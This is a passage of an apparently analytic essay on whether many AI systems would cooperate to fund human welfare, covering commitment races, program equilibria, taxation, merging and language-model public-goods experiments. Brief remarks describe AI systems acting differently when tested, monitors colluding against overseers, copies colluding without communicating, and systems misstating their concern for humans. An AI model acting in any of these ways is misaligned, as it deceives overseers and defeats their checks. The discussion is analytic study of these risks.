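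Their proof also covers only two parties. For larger groups, they ask what would happen if some parties had commitment devices visible only to their own coalition. This could matter a lot in the running example, because a private agreement among 999 systems to carry on would undo their public threat to stop. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find a similar difference in their model of contract negotiations. All the equilibria they consider are efficient with two parties, but when there are more than two and participation is voluntary, in some situations none are.

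The type of promise also matters. *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) studies games in which players can first make binding offers to pay one another for particular actions. Even when players have full information and contracts cost nothing, the outcome isn't always efficient. One of the paper's examples is voluntary contributions to a public good. A system that pays another to contribute is in effect contributing itself, so it has an incentive to leave the offer to someone else. Kalai and colleagues' devices are more powerful because they respond to the other party's device, not just its final action.

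A system can expect to free-ride if it refuses before enough others have bound themselves to pay only if all 1,000 do. Suppose 700 have done so and the rest can still adapt. If one of the rest refuses, the 700 will not pay, but the other 299 can fund the project for about 16.7 units each and still gain. A refusal leaves too few systems to cover the cost only when at least 750 have bound themselves.

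A few early refusals would do humans little harm. The danger, as with systems that remove their own concern for humans, is that too many refuse at once. If all the systems must decide at the same time, a system that binds itself never to contribute gains if at least 250 others stay free to contribute, and loses nothing otherwise. But if every system does this, none will contribute.

Some writers on AI alignment call this kind of situation a commitment race. Each party wants to bind itself before the others do, so it may commit before it has learned enough to choose well. Suppose the 1,000 systems form two blocs of 500, and each bloc acts as one.

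| | Bloc B stays flexible | Bloc B never pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc A stays flexible** | A 15, B 15 per system | A 10, B 20 per system |
| **Bloc A never pays** | A 20, B 10 per system | A 0, B 0 per system |

This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. Two blocs with good intentions can also make agreement impossible if one commits to rejecting anything but equal payments and the other to rejecting anything but payments in proportion to wealth. Each might make its commitment because it thinks it is resisting exploitation.

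One proposed answer is to make early refusal unprofitable without always punishing it. In the running example, if one system refused, the other 999 could write programs that still fund human welfare with a probability of 74 percent. The refuser would then gain 14.8 on average, slightly less than the 15 it gets by paying. An accidental refusal would end the project only about a quarter of the time, instead of every time. But the 999 would have to follow this policy even if a system had committed to refusing before they wrote their programs, when they would be better off funding the project for certain. A system that expected them to follow it anyway would have no reason to commit early. Researchers have described such policies for simple games, but they don't know how to turn them into a general method of making decisions.

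Even very capable systems might not find a solution to commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post about artificial superintelligence, argued that a system could resist pressure by not simulating the others until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The author still thinks the proposal might work, but for the narrower reason that it could stop a small conflict between commitments from growing into a disaster.

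### Programs that see only part of each other

Real AI systems may know only a little about one another, such as which company built them or how they answer certain questions. Duclaux and colleagues study how much of this knowledge AI systems need in order to cooperate. They worry that systems meant to check each other's work will cooperate against their human overseers, whereas the concern here is that systems will fail to cooperate.

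They use a prisoner's dilemma with two players. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner loses 1. Each player chooses one of eight programs, including ones that always cooperate, always defect or search for proofs. A program isn't given its opponent's code, only a probability for each of the eight programs it could be facing. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a high enough total probability. The researchers vary this threshold, which they call caution, and transparency, which is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the probabilities remove.

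They then looked for equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 and information based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation, or 0.07 when the information came from similarities in the code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. In a few narrow ranges of low transparency, populations cycled without settling.

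Some of these outcomes depend on an assumed answer to an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. Under the opposite answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

The results support the optimistic view in that two programs can cooperate without knowing everything about each other. But the results don't extend easily to 1,000 systems. Suppose each program contributes only if it is at least 80 percent confident that all 999 others will. If its errors about them are independent, it must be about 99.98 percent confident in each one. The experiment also leaves out disputes over who contributes more, because the two players contribute equally whenever they cooperate and neither can commit before the other chooses.

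Duclaux and colleagues also prove that information about the other player's program is useless if each player can change what its own program does in the actual game without changing anything the other sees. The possible outcomes are then the same as if the programs couldn't read each other, so in a prisoner's dilemma both defect. Testing a system from outside can have this weakness, because a system that recognises the tests can behave well in them and differently elsewhere.

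### What real systems would have to verify

Tennenholtz's programs are short texts on a shared computer and are trivial to check, but an AI system's decision to contribute might depend on billions of numbers in a neural network. Duclaux and colleagues see a large gap between their programs and such networks, and hope that interpretability research can identify the parts of a network's computation that others could rely on. Cooper and colleagues suggest that written instructions interpreted by a language model could also serve as the programs. Other systems could easily read the instructions, but would still need to know that the model would follow them.

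DiGiovanni and Clifton have extended simulation-based programs to groups of more than two whose members have private information, but this doesn't show that a given program controls what its owner spends. The systems might verify this more easily if they committed only their contributions rather than all their behavior. Each could place 5 units in an account controlled by a short program, which releases the money only if the other 999 accounts contain the same program and the same amount. The others would then need to check only the program, the balance, and the computer that runs the program, rather than inspect one another's values or predict what a neural network will do.

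Such accounts would make a promise to pay 5 units about as reliable as the computer that holds them. They would also make the threat to stop more reliable, but only if the systems couldn't open a second set of accounts after the first one failed. Preventing this would require each system to bind all the resources it might use to help humans, including those it acquires later and those of any successors it builds. The others would have to verify this for every system before any of them had refused, and the accounts still couldn't take payments from a system that never opened one.

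## Securing payment without a voluntary contract

Systems that never sign a contract might still contribute for other reasons. They might expect the others to stop contributing next year if they don't contribute now. A government might tax them, or they might merge with the others into a single agent. They might also believe that similar systems will decide as they do, so that their own refusal would be evidence that the others will refuse too.

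### Paying this year to keep the others paying

Suppose securing human welfare costs 5,000 units every year instead of once, and each system's stake is 20 units a year. The systems can then respond to one another's past behaviour. Under a strategy called Grim, each system pays 5 units a year as long as everyone has always paid, and stops forever once anyone fails to pay.

A system that keeps paying gains 15 a year. If it withholds one payment and the others cover the shortfall, it gains 20 that year and nothing afterwards. The economist Scott Barrett, in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives a general test for this kind of threat. If a unit next year is worth δ units today, no party gains by withholding when

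δ ≥ (gain from withholding − gain from paying) / (gain from withholding − gain once payments have stopped)

For the 1,000 systems, the right side is (20 − 15)/(20 − 0), or 0.25, so the threat works if a system values next year's benefits at least a quarter as much as this year's. In a pollution example in the FAO report, the required δ is one half, however many countries take part. Long-lived AI systems should easily meet either threshold. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) recounts that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a much more general result of this kind, a folk theorem for patient players who can see everything the others do.

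Patience can delay agreement, because terms that last a long time are more worth fighting over. If the systems expect to keep the same shares for a century, one that bargains its payment down from 5 to 4 gains overall even if the haggling delays the project by six years.

Observing everything is also difficult in a large group. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) shows that repetition often adds little when there are many players and each one's actions barely affect the signals they receive. Suppose the systems see only the yearly total, and accounting errors typically shift it by about 50 units. One missing payment of 5 units raises the chance that the total falls below any given alarm level by at most 4 percentage points. To deter a system from saving 5 units, an alarm would have to cost it at least 125 units, which is more than eight years of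 gains from cooperating. An alarm set at the level that gives this 4-point increase would also go off in about half the years in which everyone had paid.

AI systems could avoid this problem with a public ledger that shows who paid, but the ledger shouldn't rely on what the systems choose to report. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) considers players who meet at random and decide which signals about their past to disclose. If they live long enough, they almost always defect. The long lives that make AI systems patient would therefore undermine cooperation if the systems controlled their own records.

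### Threats that the group would rather not carry out

If one system misses a payment under Grim, the other 999 must each give up almost 15 units a year forever. All of them would rather forgive the offender and start again, and a system that expects this has little reason to fear the punishment. The punishment also falls on humans, who have done nothing wrong. If humans couldn't survive a year without funding, the systems couldn't resume caring for them afterward.

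Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks how many parties can sustain full cooperation using only punishments they would want to carry out. His strategy, Getting-Even, is milder than Grim. A party that has missed one payment must pay once while the others pay nothing, and then everyone resumes paying.

In Barrett's model, every contribution adds the same amount to each party's benefit. To apply it here, treat human welfare as divisible, so that each payment of 5 units funds a thousandth of it and is worth 0.02 to every system. In the year of punishment, the offender pays and each of the others gains 0.02. If they forgave the offender and all N systems paid, each would gain 0.02N − 5. They prefer to carry out the punishment only if

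0.02 ≥ 0.02N − 5, which means N ≤ 251

A group of 251 can stay together because its members can believably threaten to suspend cooperation. Full cooperation gains each of them only 0.02 units a year, so they would lose almost nothing by suspending it. In a group of 1,000, each member would lose 15 units, so the threat isn't believable.

Barrett then supposes that parties always keep the agreements they sign and choose only whether to sign. When a contribution benefits payers and non-payers equally, as it does here, the answer is still 251. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a threat that stops members from leaving also stops them from cheating. This result weakens the hope that unbreakable promises will solve the problem. Barrett thinks the real constraint is deterring free-riders, and that once they are deterred, enforcing compliance "comes free of charge".

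His model also implies that agreements achieve a smaller share of the possible gains when those gains are larger. The table shows the model's results for 1,000 systems with different stakes.

| Stake of each system | Systems that sign | Units raised for humans | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 834 | 4,170 | 83% |
| 20 | 251 | 1,255 | 25% |
| 100 | 51 | 255 | 5% |

The more the systems care, the smaller the group willing to carry on alone, so the others can leave more safely. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion using different models, in which agreements achieve little more than countries acting separately when many countries share a resource.

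The exact number of members depends on how costs change as countries reduce more pollution. In one example from the FAO report, ten countries reduce pollution, and each further reduction costs more than the last. If two countries sign an agreement, they earn 4,000 each, up from 3,800 without one, while each outsider earns 4,600. A third country can join and still earn 4,600. A fourth would earn 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out, so the agreement stops at three members and achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain.

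These results assume that parties can't bind themselves not to renegotiate. AI systems might be able to bind themselves by handing the decision to unchangeable programs before anyone refused.

A known threshold can help too. In work on climate catastrophes, Barrett finds that when countries know where the danger begins and avoiding it is valuable enough, a treaty can sustain the efficient outcome because "nature herself enforces" it. A fixed project of 5,000 units has such a threshold. If the deadline were so close that nobody could make up a shortfall, each system would be contributing 5 units to save a benefit worth 20. But there would also be no time to correct an accident.

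### Trade sanctions and newcomers

The systems could cut off trade with a refuser, which would punish it without harming humans. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and non-members, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change has no comparable way to deter free-riders. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, but Barrett says it succeeded partly because industrial countries would have wanted to ban the chemicals anyway.

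Suppose that 1,000 AI systems all trade with one another, and that each gains 0.01 units a year from each of the others. If one system refuses to pay for human welfare and the other 999 stop trading with it, it saves 5 units and loses about 10. Each of the others loses only 0.01, so their threat to stop trading is far easier to believe than a threat to abandon humans.

Cutting off trade with systems that refuse to pay works less well when many refuse, because they can still trade with one another, while the payers lose those partners and face higher bills. In this example, paying is the better choice for a system only if at least 809 others pay. Sanctions could therefore maintain an agreement that nearly every system had joined, but they couldn't build one from a few members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also warns that strong trade restrictions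 may lack credibility and legitimacy. Each payer could gain a little by trading secretly with a refuser, so the group would have to punish that as well.

New systems create another problem because they haven't promised anything. In Barrett's model, a newcomer that joins an agreement with 251 members gives up 5 units a year and adds only 0.02 to its own benefit. An existing member could also build a successor, transfer its wealth to it, and let the successor refuse to pay. The other members could respond by requiring whoever holds the resources to pay a share, but someone would have to collect it from owners who had never agreed to pay.

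Some human communities enforce such rules themselves. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved one spot along each day. They monitored each other without outside intervention, though Barrett adds that national legislation had already given their cooperative authority over such matters. Each fisher also had a private reason to defend his spot, because an intruder would take his fish. An AI system, by contrast, loses almost nothing when one other system fails to pay for human welfare.

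### Taxing the systems

Forethought prefers to keep one government, or a few, with the power to tax. In the running example, a government could hold a vote on a tax of 5 units per system. All 1,000 systems would vote in favour, like the nobles in Christiano's kingdom, because each would gain 15 units if the tax passed and nothing if it failed.

Forethought is less hopeful about social norms, partly because social pressure probably works best in communities of at most hundreds or thousands. A thousand AI systems might be few enough, but nobody knows whether they would care about praise or blame.

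The number of governments matters because governments can free-ride on one another. With three equal governments, each represents systems that value human welfare at about 6,667 units in total, so any one of them would fund it alone if the others refused. With ten, each represents only 2,000 units, so at least three must cooperate, and with a hundred, at least 25 must. If governments couldn't make agreements with one another, "a small number" would therefore have to mean very few.

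A government with the power to tax might still not spend the money on humans. Suppose a project to help humans costs 5,000 units, and 1,000 AI systems vote on whether to fund it with a tax of 5 each. If 400 systems value human welfare at 50 units each and the rest don't value it at all, the tax loses by 600 votes to 400, even though the total value is 20,000. Voters can also approve a project that costs more than it is worth to them. The tax would pass if 600 systems valued human welfare at 6 units each and the rest at nothing, although the total value would be only 3,600. Forethought accepts that even in a democracy, a minority can pay for goods it doesn't value while the goods it wants go unfunded. Giving humans votes could change the result, but if AI systems held all the power, they would have to choose to let humans vote.

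### Who would found the government?

Creating a government is itself a public good, because systems that don't help create it still benefit once the tax works. Since creating it takes resources, each system would rather let the others provide them.

A government can solve this problem by taxing everyone to repay its founders, which a voluntary fund cannot do. If 100 systems advance 30 units each, a first-year tax of 8 units per system covers both the 3,000 they spent and the 5,000 for humans, and every system still gains 12. The founders only have to lend the money, provided they can make the others pay them back.

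That condition may be hard to meet peacefully. Assadi points out that no single state has ever ruled the whole world, and that today's global institutions mostly can't use force against states that defy them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power but withholds that help from those it finds trying to build nuclear weapons. Assadi thinks a world government is more likely to form through a mixture of consent and conquest than through either alone.

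A group strong enough to collect 8 units from everyone may also be strong enough to collect 800. In principle, the other systems could pay the founders to limit their power, just as Coase's farmer pays the rancher to keep fewer cattle. A "political Coase theorem" would hold that rulers and subjects always reach such a bargain. Daron Acemoglu objects that nobody can enforce it. If the founders keep their power, they can take the payment and raise taxes anyway. If they give up their power first, the others have no reason to keep paying them.

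Suppose the 100 founders could take 100 units a year from each of the other 900 systems. Each founder would gain 900 units a year, far more than the 15 it gains from a tax spent only on human welfare. The 900 can foresee this and may oppose creating a government that would benefit everyone if it kept to its purpose. Krier acknowledges that this problem would remain even if AI agents coordinated perfectly.

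Partial limits on power may not be enough. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, tested the idea in a laboratory by varying how far players could commit themselves. Only large improvements in commitment significantly affected the players' total gains. People also cooperated more than the model predicted when commitment was weak, and less when it was strong.

AI systems might do much better if the tax collector were a program that all of them could inspect, with a limit of 5 units written into it. Assadi discusses a similar proposal for "treaty bots", robots that rivals build together to enforce their agreements. However, one of the builders could hide a flaw. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write code for inspecting dismantled nuclear weapons. The code had to look honest but accept fakes. The winning program changed how much data it analysed,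 so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. Programming languages that allow mathematical proofs about code might have prevented this trick, but the builders could still misunderstand what a correct program will do.

A tax capped at 5 units per system would no longer cover the cost of securing human welfare if that cost rose to 8,000 units. Someone would need the power to raise the cap, and the other systems would have to trust whoever held that power.

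### Merging into one agent

The systems could remove the conflict between them by merging into one. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AI systems with companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Trading involves bargaining and enforcement, while a merged company has to keep its managers and workers in line. AI systems might avoid the latter problem by building a new AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then transferring everything they own to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it, and Dai expects this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. He suggests that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one.

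If the 1,000 systems merged with equal weights, the new agent would value human welfare at 20,000 units and have nobody to free-ride on, so it would spend the 5,000.

Slight concern for humans survives the merger only if the systems include it in the goals they combine and give it enough weight. Suppose 300 systems each value human welfare at 20 units and the other 700 don't value it at all. With equal weights, the new agent values human welfare at 6,000 units and funds it. If the 300 each get half the weight of the others because they are poorer or weaker, the agent values human welfare at only 3,000 units and spends the money on something else.

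If the merged agent follows a simple weighted average and each unit spent on a private goal always adds the same value, it will spend all its remaining resources on the private goal with the most weight. The systems would therefore probably insist on terms guaranteeing each a share. A system could then claim that it doesn't care about humans and demand a larger share in return for helping to fund them. The merger removes free-riding once it happens, but systems can still misstate their concern for humans while negotiating it.

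Some systems that care about humans might not be able to join a merger. In the 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI which lets a human shut it down or change it seems unable to merge with one that doesn't, so a merger could leave out the systems that humans control. The economist Robin Hanson hoped that humans could live off their property among far more capable robots if the robots used the same laws among themselves. Dai responds that merged systems would need no laws to keep the peace with one another, so they would lack this reason to maintain laws that also protect humans.

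Systems can also choose whether to join a merger, so one can free-ride by staying out. If 999 systems merge, the new agent still values human welfare at 19,980 units and pays for it, so the last system gains 20 units by not joining. But merging may offer benefits that only members get, such as cheaper production and no more bargaining costs. If these are worth more than 5 units to each member, a system does better by joining than by free-riding.

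Those private benefits might be large. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai argues that companies stop growing partly because people with different aims are expensive to coordinate. A company whose workers were all AI systems loyal to its chief executive would avoid most of these costs and could grow much bigger. Judging by efficiency alone, he sees no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy.

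However, humans would fare very differently if copies of one AI took over the economy than if 1,000 systems merged. A merger can preserve all 20,000 units of concern. But if one system drives the other 999 out of business, and its stake doesn't grow with its wealth, only 20 units remain and humans get nothing.

Merging might be out of reach for a long time. Assadi doubts that AI systems built like today's would find their own networks much easier to read or modify than people find their brains. Dai himself thinks some systems might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had adopted the common goal, and wonders who could do this once only two groups were left. A merger would also be hard to undo, so a mistake in the common goal could be permanent.

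### Treating one's own choice as evidence

If Bob and Sally were exact copies in identical situations, they would make the same decision about the radio station. It would be impossible for only one of them to pay, so each would be choosing between a gain of 25 and a gain of 0. They wouldn't need a contract or any way to read each other's minds.

Whether Bob should pay for this reason depends on his theory of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, he considers only what his action causes. His payment doesn't cause Sally to pay, and he is better off keeping his money whatever she does, so he doesn't pay. Under evidential decision theory, he compares how well things are likely to go given that he pays and given that he doesn't. He pays, because his paying is strong evidence that Sally pays too.

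The same reasoning can work for systems that are similar but not identical. Treat human welfare as divisible again, so that each payment of 5 units is worth 0.02 to every system. Suppose that when a system learns it is going to pay, this raises its estimate of the chance that each of the other 999 pays by r. By its own evidential reasoning, it should pay if

0.02 + 999 × 0.02 × r > 5

This requires r to be more than about 25 percentage points. The threshold is about 83 points with a stake of 6, and about 5 with a stake of 100. Caring more therefore makes this kind of cooperation easier, whereas in Barrett's model it made large agreements harder to sustain. Having more systems also helps. With a million systems, if each payment still gave every system 0.02 units of benefit, an increase of 0.025 points would be enough.

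Forethought applies this argument on a far larger scale and calls it "evidential cooperation in large worlds". The universe, or a larger multiverse, may contain enormous numbers of agents that reason alike but can never communicate. If one of them spends a dollar on something they all value, it gets evidence that the others are doing the same. Forethought thinks each dollar could correspond to more than $10³⁰ of spending on the shared good. Even a single system that owned everything on Earth would then have a reason to contribute. It could not free-ride, because if it withheld its money, it would expect similar agents to withhold theirs.

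As with copies of one model, the effect shrinks when the similar agents also share a private goal. Suppose a system's choice is perfectly correlated with those of 1,000 systems, including itself, and ten of the 1,000, including itself, have the same private goal. Each unit it spends on humans then comes with a total of 1,000 units spent on humans, while each unit it spends on its private goal comes with a total of ten units spent on that goal. The ratio is 100, and in the running example the system needs a ratio above 250, so it doesn't contribute.

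Similarity can therefore hinder cooperation as well as help it. Near-copies are the most likely to decide alike, but they may also have the same private goals, in which case they gain little by switching to a shared one. Systems with very different goals would gain more, but might not reason alike. Forethought's authors disagree about how closely similarity in reasoning is linked to similarity in goals. The problem is smaller if each copy wants resources for itself in particular, because its private spending then does nothing for the others.

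A system that relies on a mistaken estimate can lose by paying. If only 100 others pay, it gives up 5 units for a benefit of 2.02. Developers might also not want AI systems to reason this way, since copies could then collude against their overseers without communicating.

The effect can also weaken when a system knows what the others have done. Suppose it checks the public ledger and sees that the other 999 have already paid. Its own choice is no longer evidence about their payments, so even by evidential reasoning it saves almost 5 units by refusing. A ledger that makes repeated play work could therefore undermine this kind of cooperation, unless the systems committed before looking at it.

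Another difficulty with appealing to distant agents is that few of them are likely to care about humans in particular. Forethought expects such cooperation to favour goods that appeal to many different kinds of mind, which could be happiness in general, or merely survival, growth and knowledge. AI systems on Earth might then spend their resources on those goods and leave humans out. Humans would do better if the widely shared value were something like treating one's creators well, which each civilisation's AI systems could act on at home, but nobody knows how common that value is.

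## How language-model agents do in tests

Mediators, side payments and readable programs can all sustain cooperation among ideal reasoners. Experiments with language-model agents show how well these tools work for real AI systems.

In *CoopEval*, the broadest comparison, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six language models four games in which self-interested players end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

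One of the four is a public goods game with three players. Each player has 1 unit to keep or contribute, and the experimenters multiply the contributions by 1.5 and divide them equally among the players. A contributed unit therefore returns 0.5 to each player, including the contributor. If all three contribute, each ends up with 1.5, and if none do, each ends up with 1. A player that keeps its unit while the other two contribute ends up with 2.

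The researchers then added one of four arrangements to each game:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again with 80 percent probability after each round, and they see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players get new partners each round but can see how those partners acted before. In one version they can also see how the partners' earlier partners had acted.
- Under mediation, a player can hand its move to a mediator with a published plan, such as "contribute for everyone if all three delegate, and otherwise keep the units".
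- Under contracts, players agree to pay one another depending on what each does, and the contract takes effect only if all of them sign.

The players wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then voted on which one to use. In theory, all four arrangements can support full cooperation. The table shows the models' payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

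| Arrangement | Average of the four games | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Reputation, partners only | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Without an arrangement, the models nearly always defected, except GPT-4o, which still free-rode about 80 percent of the time in the public goods game. Repetition helped less in that game than in the two-player games, and Tewolde and colleagues point to the difficulty of dealing with several partners at once.

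The reputation results are discouraging for the idea of a public ledger that shows which systems have contributed. A ledger would supply accurate information, but these agents used such information poorly. Showing them more of the record reduced cooperation, and they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history.

### Why contracts worked for three players

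A contract can make contributing the better choice by fining anyone who doesn't. In the public goods game, a player gains 0.5 by keeping its unit, but if it must then pay a fine of 1 to the others, it loses 0.5 overall. In 94 percent of the contracts the models proposed for this game, contributing was at least as good as keeping the unit, whatever the other players did.

The agents also agreed on contracts easily. At least one of the proposed contracts won every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. When one did, all the players signed the winning contract at an even higher rate. Mediation did worse, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that the group had chosen.

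Agreement didn't guarantee a fair division. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Claude's average is uncertain by about 0.6 points either way, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

The small group removes much of the temptation to refuse. If one of the three players won't sign and the other two contribute anyway, each of those two ends up with 1, the same as if it had kept its unit. They have no reason to go ahead, so the refuser can't expect a free ride. This changes with a fourth player, if each contributed unit is still worth 0.5 to everyone. The other three would get 1.5 each by contributing without the fourth, which would end up with 2.5 by refusing and 2 by joining. By Barrett's test of which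 threats a group would want to carry out, three players can keep an agreement that everyone signs in this game, but four can't. The systems in the running example are in the same position as the group of four.

CoopEval's rules would have prevented free riding even with four players, because a contract lapses if anyone refuses it. This is the unanimous assurance contract again, which is more likely to fail by mistake in a larger group.

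### Reasoning models and selfish instructions

An earlier experiment had suggested that free-riding occurred mainly in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose one of two groups, only one of which let members spend extra tokens to reward or punish one another. The agent then decided how much to contribute to its group's fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members.

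| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of decisions to give 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last three are reasoning models. People in the experiment that inspired this one gave 18.3 on average, about the same as Llama. o3-mini at medium effort is an exception to the pattern, since it never free-rode. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. To enforce cooperation, people punished about 1.7 times for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. Such models might therefore do less than humans to enforce an agreement that relies on members punishing refusers.

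CoopEval got a different result. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and Qwen3-30B, also not a reasoning model, defected about as consistently as the models that reasoned. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. But the 2025 experiment's prompts stated no goal, whereas CoopEval told the models to maximise their own points, so some of the defection may come from following that instruction.

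Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested how much such an instruction matters. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, an equal share of 20 units each, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out all their savings with a probability the players know.

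When that probability is zero, contributing costs the player money and protects nobody. The table shows the average contribution in this case, first with a neutral description of the game and then with an added statement that the player cares only about its own cash payoff.

| Model | Neutral description | Selfish goal added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
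| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Three of the five models went from contributing about an equal share to contributing little or nothing. So the generosity in 2025 and the defection in CoopEval are both weak evidence of what a model would do with goals of its own.

The contributions are also a poor guide to how much the models had at stake. Without the selfish goal, four of the five models gave about 20 units at every positive level of risk. When the risk is below 50 percent, a group that cares only about average payoffs does better to give nothing, because each player would be giving up half its savings to avoid a smaller expected loss. When asked separately, three of these four models mostly identified the better choice, but they still contributed the same amount. Contributions in such a game could therefore easily mislead an observer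 about an AI system's stake in human welfare, since they may reflect habit rather than preference.

### One missed payment

The pool of 120 units resembles a fixed project, because falling slightly short is as bad as raising nothing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed 2 units a round, and six copies of it reached the target in every game. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Six copies of it reached the target in 2 percent of games, although they would have reached it every time if they had repeated their ninth-round contributions in the tenth.

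Groups that rely on each member contributing an exact share are fragile when models are mixed. With one Qwen player among five copies of Gemini, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which contributed slightly more than its share, could still reach the target with a Qwen player. These results support giving a funding agreement some slack, such as a few reserve signers.

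Agents waste units when they contribute well beyond the target. Copies of Grok 4.20 always reached the target but went on contributing after the pool was full, leaving themselves only 5 units each on average. This also encouraged others to contribute less. Alongside five copies of Grok, GPT-5.6 Luna cut its contribution to 10.5 units, about half its usual share.

### Selection for higher scores

If users switch to the models that earn the most, the mix of agents will change. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with the payoffs they had measured, starting with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, models that scored above average against the current mix became more common, while the models themselves stayed the same.

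Without repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removed the more cooperative models, and the average score over the four games fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With any of these arrangements, the average rose to at least 0.99. Under them, a model that mishandles cooperation loses points itself. For example, GPT-4o scored 0.24 under mediation when the average was 0.70. As such models became rare, the others met more reliable partners and scored even higher by cooperating. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B began with the second-best score and finished with the second-worst, so its early success had depended on its partners.

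Huynh and colleagues found a less reassuring effect in their game, which has no contracts or mediators. In the first case they considered, a population of six agents who all play in the same group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. This happens because everyone in a group faces the same risk, so whoever contributes less does better than the others, even if the whole group ends up poorer. When the risk of catastrophe was 90 percent, the selected models reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for a model chosen at random.

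In a population of 30 agents that meet in random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. An agent that causes its group to fail now falls behind agents in groups that succeed.

AI systems that fund human welfare would be closer to the population of six, because all 1,000 would share one fund. A system that doesn't pay keeps 5 more units than one that does, whether or not the project succeeds. CoopEval's better result depends on arrangements that leave defectors worse off, and the systems would have to set these up before selection removed the systems that favored them.

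### Commitments that use up resources

CoopEval's contracts cost nothing to create or enforce. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) studied commitments that affect the finances of whoever arranges them. They ran seven language models in three simulations: 15 depositors who could withdraw their money from a bank, eight lenders who could refuse to renew a borrower's loans, and 15 backers of a crowdfunding project.

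The crowdfunding game is close to an assurance contract. Each backer can pledge 1 unit, and backers get their money back if the project doesn't launch. The project needs 14 pledges within nine rounds, so it can still launch if one backer refuses. Without any further mechanism, 77 percent of the projects launched. The bank survived 23 percent of the time and the borrower 17 percent, although both would have survived if enough participants had stayed.

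The researchers then let agents make commitments that the simulation enforced. In one version, the bank, borrower or founder offered participants a payment for committing, due only if the venture succeeded. In another, the same party asked them to commit without payment. In a third, the participants formed their own coalition. The table gives total welfare on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0) to the best (1).

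| Mechanism | Bank | Borrower | Crowdfunding | Projects launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 77% |
| Paid commitments | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 97% |
| Unpaid agreements | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 86% |
| Participants' coalition | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 86% |

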